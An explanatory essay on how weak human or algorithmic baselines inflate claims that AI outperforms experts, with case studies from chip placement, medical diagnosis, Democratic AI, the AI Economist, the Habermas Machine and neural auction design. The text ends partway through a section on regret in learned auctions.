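# Weak human baselines in claims that AI outperforms expert design

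## What does it mean for AI to outperform expert design?

Researchers and companies often report that an AI system outperforms human experts at designing something, such as a tax rule, an auction, a computer chip or a drug molecule. Every such report depends on a baseline, which is the person, method or result that the researchers compare the AI system with. A baseline is weak if it performs clearly below what competent people could achieve with the time, tools and knowledge available to them. An AI system can beat a weak baseline without being better than the experts readers have in mind.

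In chip design, claims that AI outperforms experts have covered both better layouts and comparable ones. Engineers have to decide where on the silicon each memory block and logic gate goes, and a bad arrangement makes the chip slower, larger or less power-efficient. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) reported that a Google system produced layouts in under six hours that were "superhuman or comparable". The abstract of the journal version, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, describes the layouts as "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". A later Google DeepMind announcement, *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, uses "superhuman chip layouts" in its subtitle and includes "or comparable" only in the body text.

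The claim has five parts:

- The system was a program that had already practised on 20 other chip blocks.
- The task was to arrange five new blocks.
- The metric was really several metrics, among them timing, area, power and wire length, which a commercial design tool calculated for each layout.
- The baseline was the work of a production chip design team.
- The budget was at most six hours per block for the program, and several weeks of revision with a commercial tool for the team.

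A change to any of these can change the verdict. Take timing. On all five blocks, the program's slowest signal path missed its deadline by less than the engineers' did. But the engineers had the smaller total of missed deadlines on three of the five. "Superhuman" just means better than humans, and the claim is complete only when it comes with which humans, on what task and under what conditions. (Whether this particular comparison was fair remains in dispute; Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, defend it against critics.)

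The chip program learned by reinforcement learning, as do several other systems about which similar claims are made. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and adjusts itself over many rounds to make high-reward actions more likely. Each of the chip program's actions placed one component on the chip, and it received a reward only when the layout was complete.

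That reward had to be quick to compute, because the program needed hundreds of thousands of examples and a commercial tool can take many hours to evaluate one design. So Mirhoseini and colleagues rewarded the program for low estimated wire length and low estimated congestion. This reward is a proxy metric, a quick measure that stands in for the result that matters.

### Four kinds of baseline

Suppose a parcel company wants to know whether a program plans its vans' daily rounds well. It could compare the program with a dispatcher who has planned rounds in that city for fifteen years. This would be an expert baseline, which comes from people who do the task professionally or at the top level. It could also compare the program with an office temp who plans the rounds from a street map. This would be a lay baseline, which comes from people without professional skill in the task.

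The company could also leave people out of the test. It might use a fixed rule, such as "always drive to the nearest remaining address". This is an algorithmic baseline, which is a method or formula that a human wrote. Or it might use the average number of parcels each van delivered per day last year, which is a historical baseline.

What it means for a van-routing program to "beat humans" depends on the baseline. If it beats a professional dispatcher, it has beaten one professional's skill. If it beats a temp, any dispatcher might have done the same. If it beats the rule of always driving to the nearest address next, it has beaten one human idea about routing, and perhaps not the best one. If it beats last year's average, the difference also includes the effects of everything else that changed, such as new vans or a milder winter.

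Even human baselines vary widely, as published standards for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full breadth of human ability) show. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI system. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult". The "Levels of AGI" scale, as summarised in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), sets "expert" at the 90th percentile of skilled adults and reserves "superhuman" for systems that outperform everyone. A system could beat most of Burnell and colleagues' sample and still fall short of the median skilled adult. A lay sample makes sense for measuring general abilities such as memory or attention, but it would be useless for chip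 layout, because almost any working program would outperform the average school leaver.

Weak human baselines have already been a problem in language tests. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found that the best systems beat the human scores on 6 of the 10 tasks in SuperGLUE, a language-understanding test. But many of the human scores came from crowdworkers who answered only a small part of the test, some for as little as $3.60 an hour. They added that nobody had shown that humans were still better, either.

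### Six ways a baseline can be weak

The simplest fault in a human baseline is choosing the wrong people. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems build software agents for business tasks, had two people attempt each task under closely matched conditions and allowed them to use an AI coding assistant. The AI system trailed the stronger person on most tasks. It would have looked better if the baseline had included only the weaker person from each pair.

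People may also get too little time or practice. In *PaperBench* (2025), AI systems and humans tried to reproduce published AI research. OpenAI's o1 model led at first and would have won a twelve-hour test, but the humans overtook it after 24 hours. The humans' scores rose slowly early on, perhaps because they were still digesting the paper.

Having less information is a handicap too, and it is easy to overlook whether both sides know the scoring rule. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose and interpret machine-learning experiments. On four tasks, two models were denied the scoring rule and the data for checking progress. Their efficiency relative to human experts fell to 49 and 40 percent of its usual level, though with so few tasks neither drop is statistically significant. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, this comparison put the models at a disadvantage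 because the experts had worked with the scoring information. People would presumably also do worse without knowing how the scoring works.

A baseline can also be weak because it has poorer tools. For an algorithmic baseline, this usually means that nobody has tuned the method, or adjusted its settings to the problem. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) reports an example involving its own method, which gained 41 percentage points over the baseline on three audio datasets in an earlier version of the benchmark. The advantage disappeared when the comparison included a tuned version of XGBoost, a standard prediction method. *Can AI be Easy?* (2026) says that software engineering research has repeatedly found that an elaborate method's advantage shrinks once someone builds a simple baseline with care.

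A fifth problem arises when the AI system was trained on the metric but the engineers were working toward a different goal. Engineers try to produce a chip that works, so if someone scores their layouts on estimated wire length, they may lose partly because they weren't trying to minimize it. Mirhoseini and colleagues avoided the crude form of this problem by comparing the program with the engineers on a commercial tool's output rather than on the proxy used as the reward.

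The last fault is selective reporting. Suppose a program and an equally good design team compete on 20 chip blocks. The program will win about ten by luck. A paper that reports only those ten shows a perfect record, even if the team was excellent and had all the time it wanted. This is a separate fault from a weak baseline, and *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), a study of machine learning for the equations of fluid flow, treats it separately. But the two add up, because weak baselines make individual results too positive and selective reporting hides the negative ones.

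### Accurate numbers, wrong conclusion

A study with any of these faults can report correct numbers and still not support the conclusion people draw from it.

In medical diagnosis, for example, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into an interactive exercise. The doctor or AI system starts from a short summary, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. The paper's most accurate AI configuration got 85.5 percent right. The 21 physicians, who worked on the newest 56 cases, averaged 19.9 percent, and the best reached 41 percent.

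The measurement looks sound. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the exercise software's answers to questions and test orders and found none that leaked the diagnosis. The AI systems' headline scores cover all 304 cases, which is a mismatch, but these systems tended to do better on the newest 56, so it doesn't explain the gap.

The 21 physicians in the baseline were all generalists, who might refer the more complex of these cases to specialists. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source. Nori and colleagues banned searching because the original cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer. The physicians had no time limit but were told to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The researchers call their physician figures a "first-order approximation".

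The study shows that the system far outperforms generalists who work alone, from memory, on very hard cases. It may well also outperform a hospital's specialists when they have colleagues and reference works to hand, but the study didn't test that. Accounts of the result tend to leave out these conditions. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* gives the accuracy as "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the result among those where AI has crossed the expert baseline, and only the note underneath mentions generalists without search.

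AI can outperform even a strong human baseline. For their main comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experienced researchers and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of preparatory reading. They gave humans and AI models the same limits, 40 hours of computing on one processor within 120 hours overall, and kept only the best human attempt at each task. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 still used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95 percent confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37).

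That is close to a matched budget, in which both sides get comparable time, computing power, information, attempts and tools. The match isn't perfect, because the experts had to design and interpret their experiments without AI help. But an expert attempt cost far more, at $9,123 on average compared with $282 for an Opus 5.5 attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn treat the result as relative to their tasks, their computing budget and the skill of their experts.

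### How a 20 percent lead becomes 2 percent

In the parcel company example, with invented numbers, the program's plan lets the depot deliver 306 parcels a day. The company tests it against the same dispatcher three times, under better conditions each time. The program's lead is the difference between the two scores, divided by the dispatcher's score.

| What the dispatcher gets | Dispatcher | Program | Program's lead |
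|---|---|---|---|
| One hour and a paper map | 255 | 306 | 20% |
| A full day and a paper map | 280 | 306 | 9% |
| A full day and mapping software with live traffic | 300 | 306 | 2% |

The program's score stays the same, and all three measurements are correct. But 45 of the 51 parcels in the original lead came from the dispatcher's working conditions, and one lucky day could account for the other six.

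Which row matters depends on the decision. A depot that already has the software and a dispatcher with time to use it stands to gain 2 percent, while one with a rushed dispatcher and a paper map would gain 20 percent, so the top row is the right comparison for the second depot. Nori and colleagues make a similar point when they suggest that their system could help most in remote and under-resourced settings. But the top row can't support the general claim that the program plans routes better than experts do.

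### Trusting AI to check work

The same question comes up when a company considers using AI for oversight, the work of checking, judging and correcting AI systems and their output. Suppose an AI reviewer finds more faults in computer code than human reviewers who had ten minutes per program and couldn't run the code. A company that handed reviewing over to the AI because of this result would give up a careful process because the AI beat a careless one. Weak baselines therefore encourage companies to hand over oversight too early. This mistake is harder to notice than a mistake in design. Somebody finds out when a poor chip layout runs hot or slow, but a fault that the checker misses looks the same as no fault, and the people who might have caught it may have moved to other work. The existing evidence doesn't justify much confidence. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed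 115 human baselines and judged current methods neither rigorous nor well documented enough to reliably measure differences between AI and human performance. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who compared AI and human reviews of Nature-family papers commented on the AI reviewers' weaknesses about twice as often as on their strengths.

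## Did AI-designed economic rules beat good human ones?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that people pursuing their own interests still produce a good outcome. Parents use it when they let one child cut the cake and the other pick a slice. The first child cuts evenly because the other would take the larger piece.

Choosing rules gets harder when people can hide what they want. Suppose a painting is worth £100 to Ana and £80 to Ben, and each makes one sealed bid. If the winner pays their own bid, Ana has a reason to bid low, but if she bids less than Ben, he gets the painting even though he values it less. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, Ana may as well bid the full £100. She will pay Ben's £80, and a lower bid couldn't reduce that price but could lose her the painting. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism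 design*, use this second-price rule as an example of a design that gives people a reason to be honest.

Economists can prove which rule is best only in fairly simple settings. The mathematics becomes intractable for anything like a real tax system, so researchers have started training AI systems to search for rules instead. Three of these projects reported that the AI did better than a human alternative: DeepMind's Democratic AI, Salesforce's AI Economist and Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine.

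### A game about sharing money

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) tested its AI designer on an investment game for four online players. In each of ten rounds, every player receives coins and decides how many to put into a common fund, keeping the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and then a rule divides it among the four.

When the rule splits the fund equally among the four players, each coin a player puts in grows to 1.6 coins, and the player gets back a quarter of that, 0.4. The player loses 0.6 coins, and the other three gain 1.2 between them. The group does best if everyone puts in everything, but each player does best by putting in nothing and taking a share of what the others put in, which economists call free riding. Under the equal split, contributions fell as the rounds went on.

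Koster and colleagues also made the game unequal. One player always received 10 coins a round. The other three received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the condition. They then took three rules from political philosophy as human-made baselines:

- Strict egalitarian: everyone gets the same share of the fund.
- Libertarian: everyone gets back 1.6 times what they put in.
- Liberal egalitarian: shares depend on the fraction of their coins that players put in, so 2 coins out of 4 count as much as 5 out of 10.

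All three belong to a larger family of rules with two adjustable numbers, v and w. For each player, let c be the contribution in coins and p the contribution as a fraction of the coins received. Let c′ and p′ be the averages of those quantities for the other three players, and C and P their totals over all four. Then

payout = v × relative part + (1 − v) × absolute part

absolute part = 1.6 × [w × c + (1 − w) × c′]

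relative part = 1.6 × (C / P) × [w × p + (1 − w) × p′]

The number w sets how much a payout depends on the player's own contribution rather than everyone else's. The number v sets whether contributions are measured in coins or as a fraction of what the player could afford.

If the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the three poorer players each put in all 4 of theirs, the fund holds 17 coins, which grow to 27.2.

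| Rule | v | w | Richer player gets back | Each poorer player gets back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | any | 1/4 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 0 | 1 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1 | 1 | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player puts in 5 coins and gets 3.9 back. Real players noticed such losses. When Koster and colleagues tested the three rules on 756 people, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute under the liberal egalitarian rule, but the richer player's contributions stayed flat, and they were lower when the other players were poorer. To win votes, a designer has to please the three poorer players without discouraging the richer one, who has most of the money, from contributing.

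### How the AI found its rule

Training the AI on live players would have taken far too long, so Koster and colleagues built simulated ones. They collected about 4,000 records of people playing earlier versions of the game and trained neural networks to predict what a person would contribute next. The simulated players also voted, and they were more likely to vote for a rule the more it had paid them relative to the coins they received. This relative payout had been the best predictor of people's votes in pilot studies.

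The AI designer was another neural network. It used each player's coins and contribution for the current round to calculate the four shares of the fund. Reinforcement learning trained it to win more votes from the simulated players against a rival rule.

Koster and colleagues chose the AI's rival by running a tournament among rules from the v and w family, with simulated players voting. The liberal egalitarian rule beat all the others. They trained the AI against it, then recruited extra people for the real vote between the two because they expected a close result. Testing against a strong rival in this way is good practice that many papers don't follow.

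The rule learned in training was mostly liberal egalitarian, but players who put in less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back.

### Results against human-written rules

New groups of players then tried the AI's rule and one of the human-made rules for ten rounds each. Nobody told them how either rule worked. Afterwards they voted on which rule to play under again for more money. The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 percent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule.

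The last figure seems slightly too high. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues' preprint (2022), *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, lists votes for each condition that add up to 951 out of 1,768, or 53.8 percent, but both versions of the paper divide 951 by 1,744. The larger total is probably right, because it also fits the number of participants that the paper gives for its first three experiments, though the winner is the same with either total.

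The liberal egalitarian rule, which humans took from philosophy, may well have beaten the AI's rule where inequality was greatest. Koster and colleagues report that the AI's rule got 47.4 percent of the vote against it under the most unequal conditions, with no reliable difference between the two. That figure combines two conditions. The AI's rule got 51.8 percent when the poorer players had 4 coins each, but only 43.5 percent when they had 2 coins each, with 210 of 372 players preferring the human-made rule. Neither version of the paper tests the 2-coin condition separately, and the journal version's tests are one-sided, so they could detect a win for the AI but not a loss. Players in the same group also tend to vote alike, which makes the 43.5 percent less certain than it would be with 372 independent votes.

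The AI's rule did best when all four players received 10 coins, winning 64.5 percent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. In theory, this condition left the least room for improvement, because the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are then the same, and rational players who understand that rule can't do better under any other. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include five of the original authors, suggest that the AI's rule paid players extra for contributing, so people who didn't know the rule learned faster that contributing was worthwhile. If so, part of the AI's advantage comes from keeping the rules secret, whereas governments normally publish theirs. Koster and colleagues say it is an open question whether players would have behaved differently if the rules had been explained to them.

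### Sixty-one referees with an hour of training

Koster and colleagues compared the AI with human designers last. They recruited 61 people who had played the game before, through the same crowdsourcing platforms, and trained them for about an hour as referees who would divide the fund. Each referee earned £2 for every vote won. Then 244 new players were due to play one game under the AI's rule and one under a human referee, with 10 coins for the richer player and 4 for each of the others. Some players dropped out and 219 voted, according to the preprint's supplement. The journal version reports that 62.4 percent voted for the AI, while the preprint gives 63.3 percent.

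The test was fair in several respects. The referees practised on the same simulated voters as the AI, and they could remember what each player had done in earlier rounds, which the AI couldn't. The researchers also slowed the AI's decisions to a human pace, so that players wouldn't prefer it just for being quick, and they picked a condition that had been hard for the AI.

The referees were a lay baseline, and they had far less practice than the AI. They divided the fund by hand each round, taking 33 seconds on average, and never designed a rule. They had played three ten-round practice games and a five-round refresher, whereas the AI had tested its rule in about 5.1 million simulated games.

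Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the referees had less training data, but argue that people bring a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair treatment. They conclude, "we think they represent a strong baseline".

People learn a good deal about fairness from everyday experiences such as sharing a restaurant bill, while the AI had to learn it from data. But the referees' mistakes were about this particular game rather than fairness in general. Compared with the AI, they let payouts depend less on what players had contributed. They were reluctant to give the richer player very little, and they rewarded the poorer players too little for being generous. To avoid these mistakes, a referee has to know how strongly contributions respond to payouts over the game's ten rounds, which ordinary life doesn't teach and three practice games probably don't either.

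Readers can also check the defence against numbers in the preprint, because the AI's rule faced four other opponents, three of them human-made formulas, under the same division of coins.

| Opponent (richer player 10 coins, others 4 each) | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian rule | 70.3% |
| Libertarian rule | 66.7% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 51.8% |
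| AI rule trained on simulated rational players | 51.4% |

The referees did somewhat better than two of the formulas and much worse than the third. A referee who applied the liberal egalitarian formula would probably have come close to a tie with the AI. The comparison is indirect because different groups of players cast the votes, but it suggests that the 61 referees were a weaker baseline than a one-line formula that Koster and colleagues had already tested.

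### What an economist might have done

An economist with the same simulator could have gone further than the liberal egalitarian rule. The v and w family cannot express a cut-off, such as "pay almost nothing to anyone who puts in less than half". That cut-off is the AI's main addition, and there were good reasons to try it, because researchers already knew that people in such games like to be able to punish free riders and that punishment raises cooperation. Koster and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Gürerk, *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, on this point. They also mention earlier experiments in which players voted on minimum contributions or on excluding people from the group.

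The economist could add a cut-off to the formula as a third adjustable number and try ten values of each, which makes 1,000 rules. In their tournament, Koster and colleagues judged each rule on 4,096 simulated games. Testing 1,000 rules that way would take 4.1 million games, fewer than the AI used. The economist would then have a simple rule with a cut-off, tuned on the same simulated voters, and could test it with real players.

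This economist might still lose, because the AI could choose from a much wider range of rules and some of its advantage may lie in details that can't be expressed in three numbers. An economist who trusted standard theory and ignored the human data could do worse. Koster and colleagues trained a second AI on simulated players who were purely rational, and its rule got only 42.8 percent of the votes against the original AI's rule across all conditions. It gave most of the money to the poorer players, so the richer player stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off.

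Even a tie would be a real achievement in automation, because the AI found its rule without anyone suggesting a cut-off. But a tie would mean dropping the claim that the AI designs better rules than people do.

Tacchetti and colleagues review several follow-up studies, including one in which an AI designer trained without any human-made rival again beat rules that people had devised. They mention no repeat of the referee test with economists or other skilled designers. Doubt about the human designers' skill is a reason to expect that a stronger baseline would have narrowed the gap, but these studies don't test that or measure by how much.

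Published criticism has focused on other issues. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh object to the word "democratic" and don't discuss the referees. They regard the project as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and point out that democracy also involves leadership, organised groups and argument that changes people's minds. Their criticism also bears on what the vote measures. According to the preprint's survey, players based their votes mostly on which rule they thought would make them personally better off. A majority in a coin game is a rather loose proxy for good policy. Koster and colleagues say that their results don't support government by AI.

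### The AI Economist and the Saez formula

The AI Economist's main comparison used existing tax systems and a formula as baselines, and no human designers took part. Its headline result was a 16 percent improvement.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) simulates an economy in which four AI workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. Some workers earn much more per house than others. The simulation runs for ten tax years. An AI planner sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The workers and the planner both learn by reinforcement learning, so the workers keep adapting to the taxes while the planner adapts to the workers.

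The planner aimed to maximise equality times productivity. Productivity is the workers' total income. Equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. High taxes raise equality but discourage work, and multiplying equality by productivity penalises a planner that neglects either.

The strongest baseline was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. For people at a given income it sets the tax on each additional coin at

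tax rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

Here G is the weight that society gives to people above that income, a describes how incomes are spread out around it, and e is the elasticity, which measures how strongly people's earnings respond to taxes. The more taxes discourage work, the lower the tax rate the formula gives. For example, with invented values of 0.4 for G and 2 for a, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 26 percent, and an elasticity of 3 gives 9 percent.

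Whoever applies Saez's formula has to supply the elasticity, so it is easy to handicap the formula by accident. In 2020 Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the simulated workers' incomes with a standard regression. The formula was also at a disadvantage because Saez derived it to maximise a weighted sum of people's wellbeing, whereas the contest was decided by equality times productivity, the measure the AI had trained on.

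The journal version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), dealt with both problems. The researchers tried a range of elasticities in each setting and kept the one that gave the formula its best score. With four workers, the best value was around 3, whereas regression gave 0.87. They also added a comparison based on a weighted sum of wellbeing, the kind of goal the formula was designed for.

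| AI planner's gain over the Saez formula (2022) | Four workers | Ten workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality times productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |
| Weighted wellbeing | over 8% | 2% |

The 16 percent from 2020 is therefore out of date, and the gain was much smaller with more workers and a goal that suits the formula. The drop of 4 percentage points doesn't isolate the effect of tuning the baseline's elasticity, because training was also longer in 2022, at a billion samples instead of 400 million. But the AI stayed ahead after its developers strengthened the baseline, which counts in its favour.

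### Is a static formula the right baseline?

Zheng and colleagues also tested the planner in a much simpler economy, where 100 workers each decide once how much to work and nobody trades. Saez's formula is optimal under these conditions, and the AI planner arrived at almost the same tax rates and the same level of wellbeing. This is a useful check on the experiment, because an AI that seemed to beat the optimum would have pointed to a mistake.

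The larger economy breaks the formula's assumptions. Saez's analysis treats each person's response to taxes as independent of everyone else's. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder leads that builder to buy less wood and stone, so the poorer workers who sell them earn less too. Workers also learned to shift income between years to pay less tax, which is impossible in a one-period economy. The AI planner's win in this setting shows that a formula for a static economy falls short in a changing one. An economist could have predicted this shortfall without running the simulation, but not its size.

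One defence of using the Saez formula is that no other formula was obviously better. Economists have studied taxes in changing economies for decades, but Zheng and colleagues say this work has produced concrete results only for economies with two periods. The Saez formula is also prominent, and its tax rates could change during the simulation because the researchers kept updating it with the workers' latest incomes.

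A tax economist with access to the simulator wouldn't have to rely on a formula. The AI planner could set each of the seven tax rates at any of 21 levels, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five. That allows about 1.8 billion tax schedules, too many to try one by one, but the economist could start from a sensible schedule and adjust one bracket at a time. This would be slow because the simulated workers need time to adapt to every change. The 2022 comparison didn't include a schedule that a person had tuned for this economy; its four planners were the AI, the Saez formula, a version of the US federal income tax and no tax at all.

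Some results suggest that such a schedule could do well. The US federal tax rates often beat the Saez formula on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers, even though nobody had designed them for a simulated economy of wood, stone and houses. In one of the ten-worker maps, the difference between the US rates and the AI planner wasn't statistically significant. So the AI's gain over the Saez formula can overstate its lead over the best available baseline.

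In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also had people play a version of the game. They recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who earned real money under each tax system. The researchers removed trading because they couldn't make an interface for it that people found usable. On equality times productivity, the AI's tax schedule did about as well as the Saez formula, so the 16 percent lead disappeared. The AI's schedule did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with less money. The AI had trained only on simulated workers and the researchers didn't retrain it, so roughly matching the strongest baseline is respectable, but the headline figure would lead a reader to expect more.

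The score also doesn't measure whether voters would accept these taxes. Tacchetti and colleagues note that the original AI planner took more than 50 percent at every income level and up to 80 percent from people on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. An economist advising a finance ministry has to propose taxes that voters would accept, but in a contest scored on equality times productivity, that constraint would only lower the economist's score. Zheng and colleagues say their results aren't ready for use in real policy.

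### Mediators drawn from the group

Voting and taxation leave out political discussion. Tacchetti and colleagues concede that training an AI on votes captures "only a limited version of democracy", and hope that language models can also help people deliberate.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system meant to help small groups agree on political questions. Members write down their opinions, and the system drafts a statement that the whole group might accept. The members then criticise the draft, and the system revises it.

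For the comparison with people, one member of each group acted as mediator and wrote statements from the same opinions. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. The baseline was again lay people doing an unfamiliar job, as in the referee test, but the AI's margin was smaller. If professional mediators wrote statements even moderately better than a randomly chosen participant's, the AI's lead could disappear. This too is only an argument until it is tested with professionals.

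Such a test would need more than better writers. Professional mediators spend much of their time asking questions. They talk to people separately, find out why they hold their positions and judge when a group is ready to compromise. They have little chance to do any of this when the task is to turn written opinions into a written statement. A professional might beat the AI easily in a live meeting but only narrowly in a written exercise. But few groups of citizens can afford a professional mediator, and for a group that would otherwise rely on one of its own members, the 56 percent figure already comes from the right comparison.

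## Do neural-network auctions earn more than known auctions?

Auctions have a stronger baseline than the tax and sharing experiments did. Economists have known since 1981 which auction earns the seller of a single item the most. They have no general solution for selling several items, so since 2017 researchers have trained neural networks to design these auctions, and have reported more revenue than known auctions earn. But many of these comparisons are between auctions that meet different constraints. The known auctions give bidders no reason to lie about what the items are worth to them, while the learned auctions can leave them a small reason to lie.

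### Why lying matters for revenue

An auction is truthful, or incentive compatible, if an honest bid is at least as good for the bidder as any other bid, whatever the other bidders do. The second-price auction for the painting is truthful, but an auction where the winner pays their own bid isn't, because it gave Ana a reason to bid low.

Researchers usually calculate revenue by assuming that everyone bids honestly, which is only safe if honest bidding is each bidder's best strategy. Suppose two bidders each value an item at a random amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. If the winner pays their own bid and both bid honestly, the seller earns the higher of the two values, which averages 2/3. But the sensible strategy is to bid half of one's value, so the seller would actually earn an average of 1/3, half the calculated revenue.

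### Myerson's solution for one item

The economist Roger Myerson worked out the best truthful auction for one item. The seller doesn't know what the item is worth to each bidder, but does know how likely the different values are. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, explain the method. The seller first converts each bid v into a "virtual value":

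virtual value = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

Here F(v) is the probability that the bidder's value is below v, and f(v) is the probability density at v. The subtracted part reflects revenue the seller loses, because letting bidders with value v win means charging less to those who would have paid more. In the standard case, the item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, who pays the lowest bid that would still have won. If every virtual value is negative, the seller keeps the item.

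With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the virtual value is 2v − 1, which is negative below 1/2. Myerson's auction is then a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2, the least the seller will accept. For two bidders there are three possibilities:

- Both values are below 1/2 (probability 1/4). The seller earns nothing.
- One value is above 1/2 (probability 1/2). The winner pays 1/2, which adds 1/4 to average revenue.
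- Both values are above 1/2 (probability 1/4). The winner pays the lower value, which averages 2/3 in this case and adds 1/6.

With the reserve price, average revenue totals 5/12. A plain second-price auction earns the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3, so the reserve price raises revenue by 25 percent. A neural-network auction that beat the plain auction by 25 percent would only match a result from 1981, and one that seemed to earn more than that couldn't be truthful.

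A simple, strong baseline for selling several items is to run a separate Myerson auction for each. *Neural Auctions Compromise Bidder Information* (Stein, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) calls this useful because it optimises revenue item by item and approaches the best possible result as the number of bidders grows. With few bidders, a seller can do better by bundling. For example, selling two items separately to one buyer earns 0.5 on average, selling them only as a pair earns 0.544, and the best truthful method earns 0.55. For two bidders and two items with evenly spread values, economists still have no exact solution.

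### How RegretNet works

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) introduced RegretNet, a neural network that takes every bidder's bid for every item and calculates each bidder's payment and chance of getting each item. A bidder who bids honestly never pays more than the expected value of what they get.

Dütting and colleagues couldn't easily force such a flexible network to be truthful, so they trained it to keep "regret" near zero. Regret is the most that a bidder could gain by lying:

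regretᵢ = E[ max over v′ᵢ of uᵢ(vᵢ; v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ]

In this formula, vᵢ is what the items are worth to bidder i, v′ᵢ is what the bidder claims they are worth, and v₋ᵢ is the other bidders' values. The bidder's utility uᵢ is the value of the items received minus the payment, and E is the average over many random sets of values. In the two-bidder auction where the winner pays their own bid, a winner who bid honestly could have saved the difference between the two values, which averages 1/3. Each bidder wins half the time, so each bidder's regret is 1/6. In a truthful auction, every bidder has zero regret.

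During training, a program searches for profitable lies by starting from a bid and repeatedly adjusting it in the direction that raises the bidder's utility. The network is then updated to increase revenue, with a penalty for the regret the search found.

In five settings with one bidder and two items, where the optimal auction is already known, RegretNet came close to the best possible revenue and learned rules for allocating the items that were similar to the optimal ones. In one setting it earned 0.554, slightly more than the maximum of 0.550 for a truthful auction. Dütting and colleagues attribute the excess to RegretNet's small remaining regret.

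Dütting and colleagues noticed the same problem in a competing method. With two bidders and three items, an older method, linear programming, earned 1.53 and RegretNet earned 1.291. They rightly didn't count the higher revenue as a win, because the older method used a coarse grid of values, which gave it a regret of 0.019 and meant it sometimes charged bidders more than their items were worth to them.

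### How large is the lead?

RegretNet's advantage depends heavily on the baseline, as in the parcel company example. The table shows average revenue for two bidders and two items, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most of the figures come from *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson, 2022), which describes a trained auction that is exactly truthful.

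| Truthful auction | Revenue | Lead of RegretNet (0.878) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain second-price auction for each item | 0.667 | 32% |
| Separate Myerson auction for each item | 0.833 | 5.4% |
| One Myerson auction for the pair | 0.839 | 4.6% |
| Curry and colleagues' learned auction | 0.868 | 1.2% |
| Mixed bundling with reserve prices | 0.871 | 0.8% |

The last row shows an earlier auction that Tang and Sandholm published in 2012, with settings optimised for two items. It earns slightly more than the learned truthful auction.

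Dütting and colleagues argued that regret was too small to explain RegretNet's lead. Regret had added only about 0.7 percent to revenue in the one-bidder case, whereas RegretNet led the best earlier auctions in their comparison by 1.9 percent. But their comparison left out the 2012 auction, which RegretNet beats by 0.8 percent, so regret could account for nearly all of that lead. The argument is stronger in another of their two-item settings, where bidders' value for the pair differed from the sum of their values for each item and RegretNet led by 3.8 percent, though an overlooked auction could shrink that lead too.

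### Measured regret is only a lower bound

The formula for regret uses the best possible lie, but a search may not find it. True regret can therefore be higher than measured regret but never lower. Large auctions have too many possible lies to check them all. If a bidder can name 1,000 different values for each of ten items, there are 10³⁰ possible bids.

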